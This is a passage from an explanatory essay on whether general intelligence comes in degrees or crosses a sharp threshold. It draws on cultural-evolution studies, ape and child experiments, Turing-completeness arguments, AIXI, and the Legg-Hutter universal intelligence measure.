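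The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. Custom required the survivors to bury these people's belongings with them. For about 40 years the group could not hunt caribou, and caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams. They remembered the lost tools but could not make them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

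### When copying doesn't help

Boyd and colleagues explain why learning from others need not make a population better adapted, even though it is usually easier than working things out. Suppose that behaviour suited to present conditions brings a benefit *b*, and that the effort of working it out reduces that benefit by *c*, leaving a gain of *b* − *c*. Someone who copies avoids that reduction, but gains *b* only if the copied behaviour still fits. If it fits with probability *q*, the copier gains *qb* on average.

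While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have worked things out for themselves, so *q* is close to 1, copiers do better than everyone else, and copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers more often copy other copiers, and because conditions change, more of what they pick up is out of date. Copying stops spreading when *qb* has fallen to *b* − *c*, which is what everyone gained before anyone copied. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, for example, copying spreads until it works only 80 per cent of the time, and everyone gains 8 on average, as before.

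Copying makes a population better off only if it also leads to better solutions. This can happen when people trust their own judgement if the evidence is clear and copy if it isn't. It can also happen when people make slight changes to an inherited tool, such as a bow, because about half of all small random changes to an imperfect bow will improve it. People can also copy whoever is most successful. A hunter who combines the best local bow with a neighbouring community's way of plaiting sinew may end up with a bow better than either community's, without inventing anything.

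### Reasoning on the spot

Steven Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) gives individual reasoning a much larger role. Plants and animals evolve their defences over many generations, but a person who understands causes can devise a trap or remove a poison within one lifetime. Language then allows everyone else to share the discovery with almost no effort. Pinker, a psychologist, sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind.

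One of his examples is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, smoked it with crusts from old termite nests, and blocked the other exits where smoke came out. After digging several holes without success, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

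Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. But someone who watches one hunt can't easily tell which is which. The man may have thought of using the vine on the spot, or his grandfather may have taught him the trick.

Both sides accept that people reason and learn from each other, but they disagree about how well people need to understand the practices they inherit. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them and their babies from toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. If people can also improve a practice without understanding it, much of human technology may need less individual intelligence than it appears to.

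### A faster wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two other colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. French students moved a weight along each of its four spokes to make it go faster. Weights near the hub make a wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries and passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain.

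The first students in each chain built final wheels that averaged about 124 metres an hour, and the fifth students' averaged about 146. The fastest possible speed was about 154. Each student also looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved no faster, and students who inherited a theory about one of the two physical factors learned less about the other.

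The test of understanding had a flaw, because one of the three possible answers, that there was no difference between two wheels, was never correct. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by the researchers who noticed the problem, suggests that students may have expected each answer to be right equally often. If so, they would have wasted about a third of their answers, which could have hidden some learning but would not by itself have kept the scores flat.

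Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, rebuilt the wheel and used longer tests without that option. This time, understanding rose along with speed, as it did in a further experiment by Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. But people may understand more because they have inherited better wheels, so these results don't show that understanding caused the improvement.

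In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tried to separate individual reasoning from cultural transmission by varying how much there was to understand. They ran two online experiments with 900 people in total. Some people adjusted a simulated wheel, while others moved four abstract sliders that followed the same physics. A third group had sliders with 20,736 possible settings, each of which paid a fixed amount that had been assigned at random. Participants could earn at most 40 pence per try.

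Earnings rose along the chains in every group, even when payouts were random and there was nothing to understand. In the first experiment, people with random payouts gained about 1.3 pence a try with each new person in the chain. People whose sliders followed the physics earned about 11 pence a try more than they did. Part of this lead may have been luck, because people tend to start with symmetrical settings, which work well on this wheel. When the researchers changed the task to remove that advantage, the lead shrank to about 4 pence, and most of it came from the first three people in each chain. People who could see the wheel did no better than those who had only the sliders.

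People can therefore improve something they don't understand by keeping what works, and reasoning helps them improve it faster. But these people were adjusting a wheel that someone else had designed. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that creating a new technology may take more reasoning than improving an existing one.

### Toddlers and apes

If people cope with new situations largely through culture, they should be unusually good at learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests involved physical problems, such as finding hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others involved learning from people, communicating with them and working out what they intended.

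The children and the chimpanzees each scored about 68 per cent on the physical tests, and the orangutans scored 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent, and both ape species scored between 33 and 36 per cent. In one test, an experimenter showed how to open a tube with a reward inside. The children generally copied the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

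Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children would have been ahead on every kind of task. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair because the children dealt with an adult of their own species and had a parent nearby, while the apes had to learn from a member of another species.

The children's age matters too. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were ahead only on the social tests, but by four they were ahead on the physical ones as well. Children may use their social skills to acquire physical knowledge, as the cultural account predicts, or they may have a more general ability that takes several years to develop. Four-year-olds have also had two more years of conversation and teaching, so these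 tests can't show how well they would have done without that help.

### The story on Simeulue

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 160,000 people in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Simeulue, an island of about 78,000 people, was close to the epicentre. The first waves reached its northern coast about eight minutes after the shaking stopped, but only seven islanders died.

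A tsunami had devastated Simeulue in 1907, and families had passed on the story of the *smong*, their word for the wave. Children learned to run for the hills after a strong earthquake. Brian McAdoo and colleagues interviewed survivors in the north of the island, and all of them had run for the hills. In Jantang, on the mainland, people had no such story and many died. Hills close behind the villages on Simeulue also helped, but the islanders had to start running before they saw a wave. A modern warning system that took 15 minutes would have been too late.

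Almost nobody on the island had experienced a tsunami before, but their culture had passed down knowledge of an earlier one. They coped far better than the people of Herculaneum had when Vesuvius erupted, but they also had less to work out. Somebody after 1907 had already connected the shaking with the wave and turned that into a simple rule. In 2004 people had to remember the rule, trust it and act on it immediately.

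### Inventing, learning and noticing

So "coping with the new" can mean inventing a solution, learning one from others, or noticing that an inherited one no longer fits. The same person can be good at one of these and poor at another. In 2011 Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a straight pipe cleaner and asked them to lift a small bucket out of a tall tube. Few of the younger children thought of bending the end into a hook, but most could make one easily after watching someone do it.

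Being good at copying may make it harder to notice when a practice doesn't fit the situation. When an adult includes pointless steps in opening a puzzle box, children copy those steps, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out. Boyd and colleagues think the children's habit usually helps, because learners often can't tell which steps matter. But it also allows useless practices to spread, and harmful ones if the harm isn't obvious.

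The rule on Simeulue has a gap of this kind. In October 2010 an earthquake near the Mentawai Islands, also off Sumatra, caused only mild shaking but raised a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. Anyone there who waited for strong shaking before fleeing would have fled too late. A person has to know something about why the rule works to see that it might fail, and here the causal understanding that Pinker emphasises is hard to replace.

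Kayak hunters in West Greenland needed all three abilities when they acquired guns. They were used to paddling hard at an animal and throwing a harpoon over the bow, but with a gun the kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed. He then fixed a partly submerged board to the stern, copying the rudders of European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied him. They were embarrassed by their clumsy versions, so they hid the boards below the waterline, and found that they could now shoot from their kayaks. Other hunters refined the design over the next 50 years. Reimer noticed the problem and transferred an idea from another kind of boat, but the solution also depended on imitation and an accident. No single person invented the finished keel.

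### Whose generality is it?

How general a person's intelligence is therefore depends on how much help we allow them. An intelligent adult alone in an unfamiliar place may not find food. With tools, teachers and several years, the same adult could become a seal hunter or an engineer. A society can do things that none of its members could do alone, such as build an airliner.

Some writers conclude that generality belongs to the group. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, takes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich the idea that the unit of adaptive intelligence is a "collective brain" and not the individual mind. This reasonably describes where inventions come from, but it leaves out a large difference between species in how much of a human culture an individual can absorb. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant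 son, Donald. Over nine months Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to many spoken requests, but never learned to speak. Donald began to imitate Gua's food calls. Chimpanzees can't easily make the sounds of speech, and some have since learned more than a hundred signs, but none has gone on to learn a trade or algebra.

Culture supplies most of the solutions, but the ability to learn them belongs to the person. We can call a person's intelligence general if we specify the tools, teachers and time available. Generality can still be a matter of degree, because one mind may need more help than another to learn the same thing.

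Culture also changes the comparison with other animals, since an engineer has had teachers and a wild chimpanzee has not. The gap would probably be much smaller if neither had been taught, though it would be unethical to raise a child that way to find out. With the best teaching available to both, the gap would be very wide, and this comparison is a better measure of generality because it includes what each can learn.

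Machines differ just as much in the help they get. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. When it answers a question that people have already answered, much of the credit belongs to them, as it does when a student answers from a textbook. A tester who wants to know whether a student or a model can invent a solution needs problems that nobody has solved in writing. Testing whether they notice when the usual answer doesn't fit requires problems that look familiar but for which that answer is wrong.

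## Is there a point beyond which a mind can learn anything?

Patient teachers can take a person from algebra to calculus to the geometry of curved space, but none has taught a chimpanzee algebra. On the strongest version of the threshold view, a person with enough time and help could learn any subject. The best arguments for this come from the theory of computation, where there is a sharp line between machines that can compute only some computable things and machines that can compute all of them.

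### A sharp line in computing

Suppose a machine checks whether the brackets in a formula match by reading from left to right and counting how many are open. If it has ten internal states and no other memory, it can distinguish only ten counts, from zero to nine, so it loses track when ten brackets are open at once. With more states it could count higher, but any finite number of states would still leave a limit.

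In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with a fixed set of rules and an endless paper tape, modelled on a person doing sums on squared paper. At each step it reads one square, and its rules determine what to write there, which way to move and what state to enter next. Such a machine can match any number of brackets, because it can keep a tally on the tape. Turing also showed that one of these machines can do the work of any other if someone writes a description of that other machine on its tape. A system that can do this is *Turing-complete*. No real computer has an endless tape, so people use the term for any computer that would qualify if its memory were unlimited.

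### From computing to thinking

In *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, Ruthenis applies this idea to minds. The argument has five steps:

1. Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing. A system that falls just short of it can never carry out some computations, however long it runs.
2. People can build a mental model of any mathematical object, if they have enough time and something to write on.
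3. Everything in the world behaves like some mathematical object, so people can model anything in the world.
4. General intelligence is the ability to plan with any such model, including one that the mind has only just built.
5. This ability depends on Turing-completeness and is all-or-nothing in the same way, so generality is too.

Ruthenis supports the second step by pointing to how people move between levels of description. They can think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market. People learn to think at each level even though the rules at one can be nothing like the rules at the next. A ball does not behave like the particles in it, for example, and the rules of grammar don't explain what makes a good plot. Ruthenis also argues that any mind in a world much larger than itself would need this ability, because it has to rely on short summaries of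 how things work and can't know in advance what kind of summary the next subject will require.

For the fourth step, Ruthenis imagines a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. The person can work out from the rules, without practising, that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on two, so the centre is a good place to start.

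Ruthenis accepts that some general minds can perform better than others. They can differ in processing power, in how often they stop to reason, in how easily instinct overrides them and in how skilfully they direct their thoughts. The sharp line is in how a mind works, so a mind that has just crossed it might have only a weak general ability and show little sign of it until much later.

The first step is correct, but it leaves out the machines in between. A machine with a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the top item, can match any number of brackets, but it can't check whether a string has equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in that order. With a second stack it becomes Turing-complete. The threshold for Turing-completeness is sharp, but machines below it also differ in how much they can compute, and animal minds could differ in a similar way.

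The second step is the weakest, because "model" can mean either carrying out a computation or understanding it. A child can turn one row of black and white squares into the next by looking up each square and its two neighbours in a table with eight entries, which gives the new square's colour. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that one such table, known as Rule 110, is Turing-complete. A patient child with unlimited paper and time could therefore carry out every calculation in quantum mechanics without learning any physics. People with pencil and paper are Turing-complete in this sense, but we can infer very little from that about what they can understand.

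To support the claim that human minds are general, Ruthenis says that nobody has yet found anything people can't model. If human minds were not general, Ruthenis would expect octopuses to succeed at things by methods nobody could understand, and much of the universe to be beyond us. Karl von Frisch's work on honeybees gives this argument some support. In the 1940s he worked out how they use a dance to direct one another to food, although no human communicates that way.

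But when people fail to model something, they may not notice. A good random-number generator follows a short rule, yet its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the starting value. If something in nature worked like that, scientists would probably record it as noise. One reader of the essay asked how anyone could test Ruthenis's claim, since we aren't aware of what we don't know.

### Universal explainers

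The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, draws a similar conclusion from the human capacity for explanation. According to a Physics Today review, the theme of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* is that people can solve problems without limit by using reason to seek explanations. Deutsch calls people *universal explainers*.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) describes thinking as guessing explanations and then criticising the guesses. Even someone copying another person making a fire must guess why they cut a groove in the wood and gather kindling. Deutsch argues that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally this way. He adds that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer does. Human brains can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which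 people can overcome with technology.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on this. Deutsch brought up the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answered that any special part of a brain that made such ideas possible would itself be a computer, sending signals to the rest of the brain. Engineers could build a device that computed the same signals, he argued, and a person fitted with it would have the same ability.

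This argument works equally well for a mouse. If engineers fitted a mouse with a computer that did all the physics, nobody would conclude that mice had been able to learn physics. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. So on his account people differ from apes in their mental software, and an argument about hardware can't show that human software will reach every explanation. To show that, he needs to claim that all thinkers create knowledge in the same way. But two minds could both work by guessing and criticism and still differ in which guesses they ever make.

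Patel's main objection was about differences between people. In a national survey, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, which meant they could not reliably do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could really have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that faulty hardware could not explain such a large number. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, and to his own relatives, who quickly learned new languages when forced to emigrate. Patel then pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat children differently because of some unmeasured trait that twins share.

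Deutsch is right that people who haven't learned something may still be able to learn it. But if every failure to learn can be attributed to motivation, upbringing or an unknown trait, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against his theory.

People with modern brains invented very little for tens of thousands of years, which raises the same problem. Deutsch thinks they could have made rapid progress, but that their cultures trained children so harshly to conform that new ideas rarely survived. He concludes that evolution favoured thinking because it helped people copy complicated skills, and that the ability to innovate was a by-product. But even if their cultures were much less oppressive, progress could have been slow because groups were small and kept losing what they had learned. And in the experiments with the rolling wheel, people improved what they inherited, apparently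 without understanding it any better, so copying may require less understanding than Deutsch believes.

Deutsch also denies that animals have a little of the same ability. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. Deutsch replied that cats inherit very sophisticated programs that can produce useful behaviour in places no cat has seen, and that another animal with the same program would do the same thing in the same situation. The claim that such animals would act alike seems too strong for the ravens that pulled up meat on a string, since some found the solution much more readily than others. If animals do have limited creativity, the ability to explain is a matter of degree, at least below the human level.

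### A very low bar

In the comments on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, cfoster0 gave the most detailed reply to Ruthenis, accepting that there may be a sharp threshold but placing it so low that many animals and machines crossed it long ago. Rule 110 is Turing-complete, and so are computers with only one kind of instruction. In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that a neural network with feedback loops can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision. Past the threshold, according to cfoster0, systems improve through more memory, better algorithms and more learned content, none of which has a single dividing line.

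Ruthenis answered that a simple algorithm for general intelligence can't have been within reach of the small networks of 1995. If it had been, programmers would have found it by hand and used it for everything from sorting lists to recognising images. On this view, general intelligence becomes useful only once a mind has a complicated model of the world to apply it to.

But cfoster0 had not claimed that the low threshold brings efficiency. Someone could in principle write a chess program in Rule 110, but it would be a terrible way to do it. Although a universal machine can run any program, people still have to find the useful ones.

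Ruthenis then distinguished the ability to build models of any kind, which requires Turing-completeness, from the ability to plan with a new model immediately, and defined general intelligence as the second. An animal that finds a strange fruit tastes it, and learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether it is good. A person can hear about a new game and work out a strategy without playing it. Ruthenis thinks animals can't do this because they learn only through experience and reward.

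Rats can do something like planning with a mental model. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding food. On the eleventh day they put food at the end. By the next day, these rats made about as few mistakes as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout before they had a use for it, then used it for a new goal almost at once. The experiment only tested finding the way, so it doesn't show that a rat could do the same with the rules of a game.

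The two then disagreed about what separates humans from other animals. cfoster0 thought language and culture were enough to explain the difference, because they let people pool what they learn. Ruthenis replied that a species can't have language and culture without general intelligence, but granted that many animals might have the same basic algorithm and less for it to work on. Another reader asked why so few other species had developed even a simple culture, and a third suggested that human hands made intelligence unusually useful.

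The simpler explanation doesn't account for Gua, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family with language and culture all around her but absorbed only a little of either. Something inside the individual must differ as well. That difference could be a new kind of planning, as Ruthenis thinks, or it could be more memory, a stronger urge to imitate, or better control of attention.

### Universal in theory, hopeless in practice

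In 2000, Hutter published AIXI, a design for a planner that can deal with any computable environment. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all these weighted programs.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. Each decision then takes roughly *t* × 2*ˡ* steps. With a limit of 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, and only one step per program, a decision would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to choose its first action.

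Researchers have built approximations of universal planning that need much less computation than the ideal version. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published one that learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified version of Pac-Man from experience. But cfoster0 argued that adding this kind of planning has brought much smaller gains than other improvements. If universality were what made a mind powerful, we would expect universal planning to bring the larger gains.

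Ruthenis replied that general intelligence lets a mind find those other improvements systematically. In the essay, Ruthenis also described it as quickly arriving at good rules of thumb without much trial and error. This describes human intelligence much better than Turing-completeness does, but speed and the amount of trial and error both come in degrees. For example, one person might need an hour to work out a strategy for tic-tac-toe, and another might need a day.

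A planner could accept some new kinds of concept and not others, much as a program can open some types of file and not others. Generality could therefore be a matter of degree even if, as Ruthenis could still say, a planner either accepts a given kind of concept or doesn't. To show that generality is all-or-nothing, Ruthenis would have to show that a mind which can use a few new kinds of concept can use all of them. The comparison with Turing-completeness suggests that this could be true, but doesn't establish it.

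Ruthenis also compares general intelligence to probability theory. A few reasonable requirements leave only one consistent set of rules for reasoning under uncertainty, so there may also be only one way to be generally intelligent. Even if there is, minds could differ in how closely they follow it, just as people differ in how closely they follow the rules of probability, which most of us break often.

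### Smooth causes and sharp effects

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted more of Ruthenis's argument than cfoster0 did. Shah agreed that universality is binary, but thought that a system becomes universal when other quantities, such as the complexity and generality of its rules of thumb, rise past some level. If those quantities grow smoothly, a system that has just become universal will be very similar to what it was just before, so Shah did not expect a sudden jump in what it can do.

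Ruthenis replied that universality makes a mind self-sustaining. Before reaching it, a mind needs experiments or outside feedback to improve its methods. Afterwards, it can invent an idea, use that idea to invent another, and continue. Shah agreed that such a feedback loop could begin at a threshold, but saw no reason to assume it would be much stronger than existing loops, such as AI researchers building systems that help them build better systems. The new loop might change how fast abilities grow without causing a jump in the abilities themselves.

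Ruthenis answered that a mind could go a long way by thinking alone, because existing data may already contain the answers to many open scientific questions. Ruthenis gave the example of protein folding, which narrow AI systems had learned to predict better than any method people had worked out by hand. This shows that people had not got everything out of the data. Thinking may be much faster than experiment, but in this case it depended on a great deal of experiment. AlphaFold, the best-known of these systems, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining.

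Another reader offered a simple mathematical picture in which steady growth leads to a sharp change. Suppose that each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. Starting from one idea, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 for *r* = 0.5, 10 for *r* = 0.9, and 100 for *r* = 0.99. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 ideas, and the much smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

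| Ideas that each idea leads to (*r*) | Total after 10 terms | After 100 terms | After 1,000 terms | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | about 2.1 million | no limit |

Two minds with *r* values of 0.99 and 1.01 would look almost the same for the first ten terms. After a thousand terms, the first mind has nearly stopped producing ideas, and the second has produced about 20,000 times as many in total. So there can be a real threshold even if the minds on either side of it work in the same way.

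A nuclear reactor can cross a threshold through gradual additions. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers. The 57th layer worked just like the others, but it took the pile past the point where each splitting atom caused, on average, at least one more to split.

The series is an analogy, and nobody has measured *r* for a mind. The value of *r* may also fall as the easier ideas run out. It could describe a society as well as an individual. Writing, schools and larger populations make it more likely that one idea will lead to another, so a society could pass the critical point while its members' brains stayed the same. That would fit with invention speeding up late in human history.

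A test could help tell these possibilities apart. Shah suggested removing an entire field, such as the theory of how difficult problems are to compute, from an AI system's training data, and then giving the system the problems that led people to invent it. Ruthenis proposed something similar with an obscure branch of mathematics. The system would have to get from an early state of the subject to a recent one through many small discoveries. Each would be easy, but there would be too many for the system to reach the end just by combining known ideas. If successive systems got steadily further, that would favour the degree view. If they all stalled early until one went the whole way, that would favour a threshold, although the series shows that the cause could still be smooth.

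### Are people bad at chess?

LeCun argues against human generality by pointing first to what brains do badly. In the dispute of December 2025, The Decoder reported, he said that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search many lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him. In their view, people call themselves general because they define generality by what people can do.

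Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that in practice any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but his claim was about what a brain could learn in principle.

Chess is therefore a poor counterexample to Hassabis. With 30 possible moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means considering 729 million lines of play. A computer can do that in seconds or minutes, but a person who considered one line a second without sleeping would need 23 years. Carlsen's weakness is in speed and memory, the limits that Hassabis sets aside. They limit people's capability but not their generality, since people did learn chess, along with thousands of other games.

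LeCun has a stronger argument, based on the number of possible problems. Suppose that the visual part of the brain receives a million signals, each either on or off, and has to answer yes or no to every combination. With two signals, there are four combinations and 16 possible ways to answer them. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations and about 10³⁰⁸ ways. With a million, the number of combinations alone has about 301,000 digits, and the number of ways to answer is 2 raised to the number of combinations. A brain can learn only a vanishingly small share of those ways.

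The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite mind or machine. A memory of *n* bits can hold at most 2*ⁿ* different programs, so no computer could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules either. Nearly all of them are also patternless lists of answers, which nobody would have a reason to learn. A mouse, a human and any future AI system would all score practically zero by this measure, so we can't use it to judge whether one is much more general than another.

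Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, and argue that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. But people can sometimes learn about things they can't perceive from their effects. In 1801 Johann Ritter discovered ultraviolet light when he noticed that a silver salt darkened fastest just beyond the violet end of the spectrum, where he could see nothing. People can also notice that a theory is missing before they are able to think of it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was slightly wrong for more than half a century before anyone had the ideas needed to explain it.

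We could still have blind spots that leave no trace we would recognise. The argument is a good reason to doubt Ruthenis's claim that people can model anything, but it doesn't identify a subject people could never learn.

This dispute is also not a stand-in for one about AI forecasts. At Davos in January 2026, both LeCun and Hassabis said that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

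### No perfect mind, but perhaps a jump

Yudkowsky accepts that no mind can solve everything and gives an example. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a scrambled code of fixed length. Computing the code is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Someone could choose a long random text, compute its code, and write a tiny program that stores the text and prints it on request. At recovering that text, the program would beat any superintelligence that had only the code.

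Yudkowsky warns that even if no mind is perfectly general, it doesn't follow that minds differ only in how many problems they solve. Nor does it follow that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is unremarkable, or that there is no reason to expect a sharp jump in AI. Drawing these conclusions is a form of the *continuum fallacy*, the mistake of denying a real difference because there are cases in between or because nothing reaches the extreme. Aircraft that leave the ground differ sharply from those that don't, even though no aircraft can fly everywhere and their ranges vary enormously.

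The warning applies to LeCun's argument if he uses it to deny that humans differ greatly from other animals. But it doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that there must have been a jump. The fossils suggest that the gap between humans and chimpanzees may exist because the intermediate species in a gradual series died out.

Aircraft also show how a threshold can arise from something that varies smoothly. The lift on a wing grows with the square of its speed, so an aircraft moving at half its take-off speed has about a quarter of the lift it needs. Once lift exceeds weight, the aircraft can leave the ground, even though the air flows over the wing in the same way as just before.

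### Which claims can be true together?

Hassabis could be right that a brain with unlimited time and memory would learn anything computable, even if real people learn only a tiny part of it. Goldfeder and colleagues reject his claim, but their best evidence supports only the point about real people. Deutsch and Ruthenis both accept, without contradiction, that there are very large differences between minds that have crossed the threshold, but they explain these differences in different ways.

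Other claims do conflict. If humans learn by the same methods as apes and just have more memory and culture, then Ruthenis is wrong that general minds work differently. If a cat at a door has even a little of a scientist's creativity, then Deutsch is wrong that only people have any. Proofs about Turing machines can't settle either question. Researchers would have to find out how brains build and use new concepts, and whether animals do some of this too.

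Even a universal mind would face practical limits. Someone who lives for 80 years is awake for about 470,000 hours. Two minds could be equally universal and differ only in speed, which is a matter of degree. But if one needed 1,500 hours to learn calculus and the other needed 1.5 million, only the first would live long enough to learn it.

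## If generality has degrees, how can it be measured?

We can compare how quickly two people learned calculus by counting the hours each needed. Comparing how general they are is harder, because generality depends on many tasks. Suppose Ana can cook and mend engines but can't swim, and Ben can cook and swim but can't mend engines. Each can do two of the three tasks. If we add diving to the list, Ben will probably score higher, and if we add tractor repair instead, Ana probably will. Any measure of generality therefore needs a list of tasks and a rule for how much each one counts.

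### Why not count every possible problem equally?

A test that gives every possible problem the same weight can't separate one mind from another, though it would seem to be the most neutral choice. David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof of this in 1997. According to their *no-free-lunch theorem*, any two methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had already published a similar result for learning from examples.

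Suppose a lamp flashes red or green four times, and someone who has seen three flashes has to predict the fourth. The 16 possible sequences form eight pairs, and the two sequences in each pair share the same first three flashes but end in different colors. Any prediction rule will therefore be right for exactly eight of the 16, whether the rule is "the same as last time", "the opposite of last time" or "always red".

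The theorem assumes that every sequence is equally likely, so the past carries no information about the future. Suppose instead that half the lamps in a town repeat their last colour 90 per cent of the time, and the other half change colour 90 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicts the last colour will be right about half the time overall. Someone who watches each lamp for a while and then predicts from its usual pattern will be right about 90 per cent of the time with both kinds, so this second method is more general across the town's lamps. It would do badly with lamps that changed their patterns just after anyone had worked them out. The town has no such lamps, but the full list of possible sequences contains enough sequences of that kind to cancel the method's gains.

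So minds can differ in generality in any world that has regularities. Chollet points out that the theorem weights all problems equally, whereas the physical laws of our universe make some problems far more relevant than others. He also concludes from the theorem that a learner has to make assumptions about its world, so the assumptions people are born with let them learn quickly but also limit what they learn easily.

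Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of intelligence that include all computable tasks. They argue that a learner with limited energy will do better by concentrating on a few tasks, because the energy available for each one shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. This is true if the learner has to master each task separately. But learning can transfer between tasks, which lets a learner master more of them, though never an unlimited number. For example, someone with 1,000 hours to learn from 1,000 manuals in a foreign language would achieve very little by spending an hour on each, but would be able to read all of them after spending 600 hours on the language.

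### Success in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures intelligence across every environment that a computer could simulate, but gives simpler environments more weight. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to this measure because the weights are unequal.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, but a good agent will change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

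The agent's *universal intelligence*, Υ, is

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight in the sum.

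Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers, followed by 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want agents to do well on average if they expect simple rules.

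A simplified example uses a world of only three environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. The third is chess. One agent is a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. The other is a simple learner that remembers its last few turns and looks a little way ahead. The program lengths in this example are much shorter than real ones would be.

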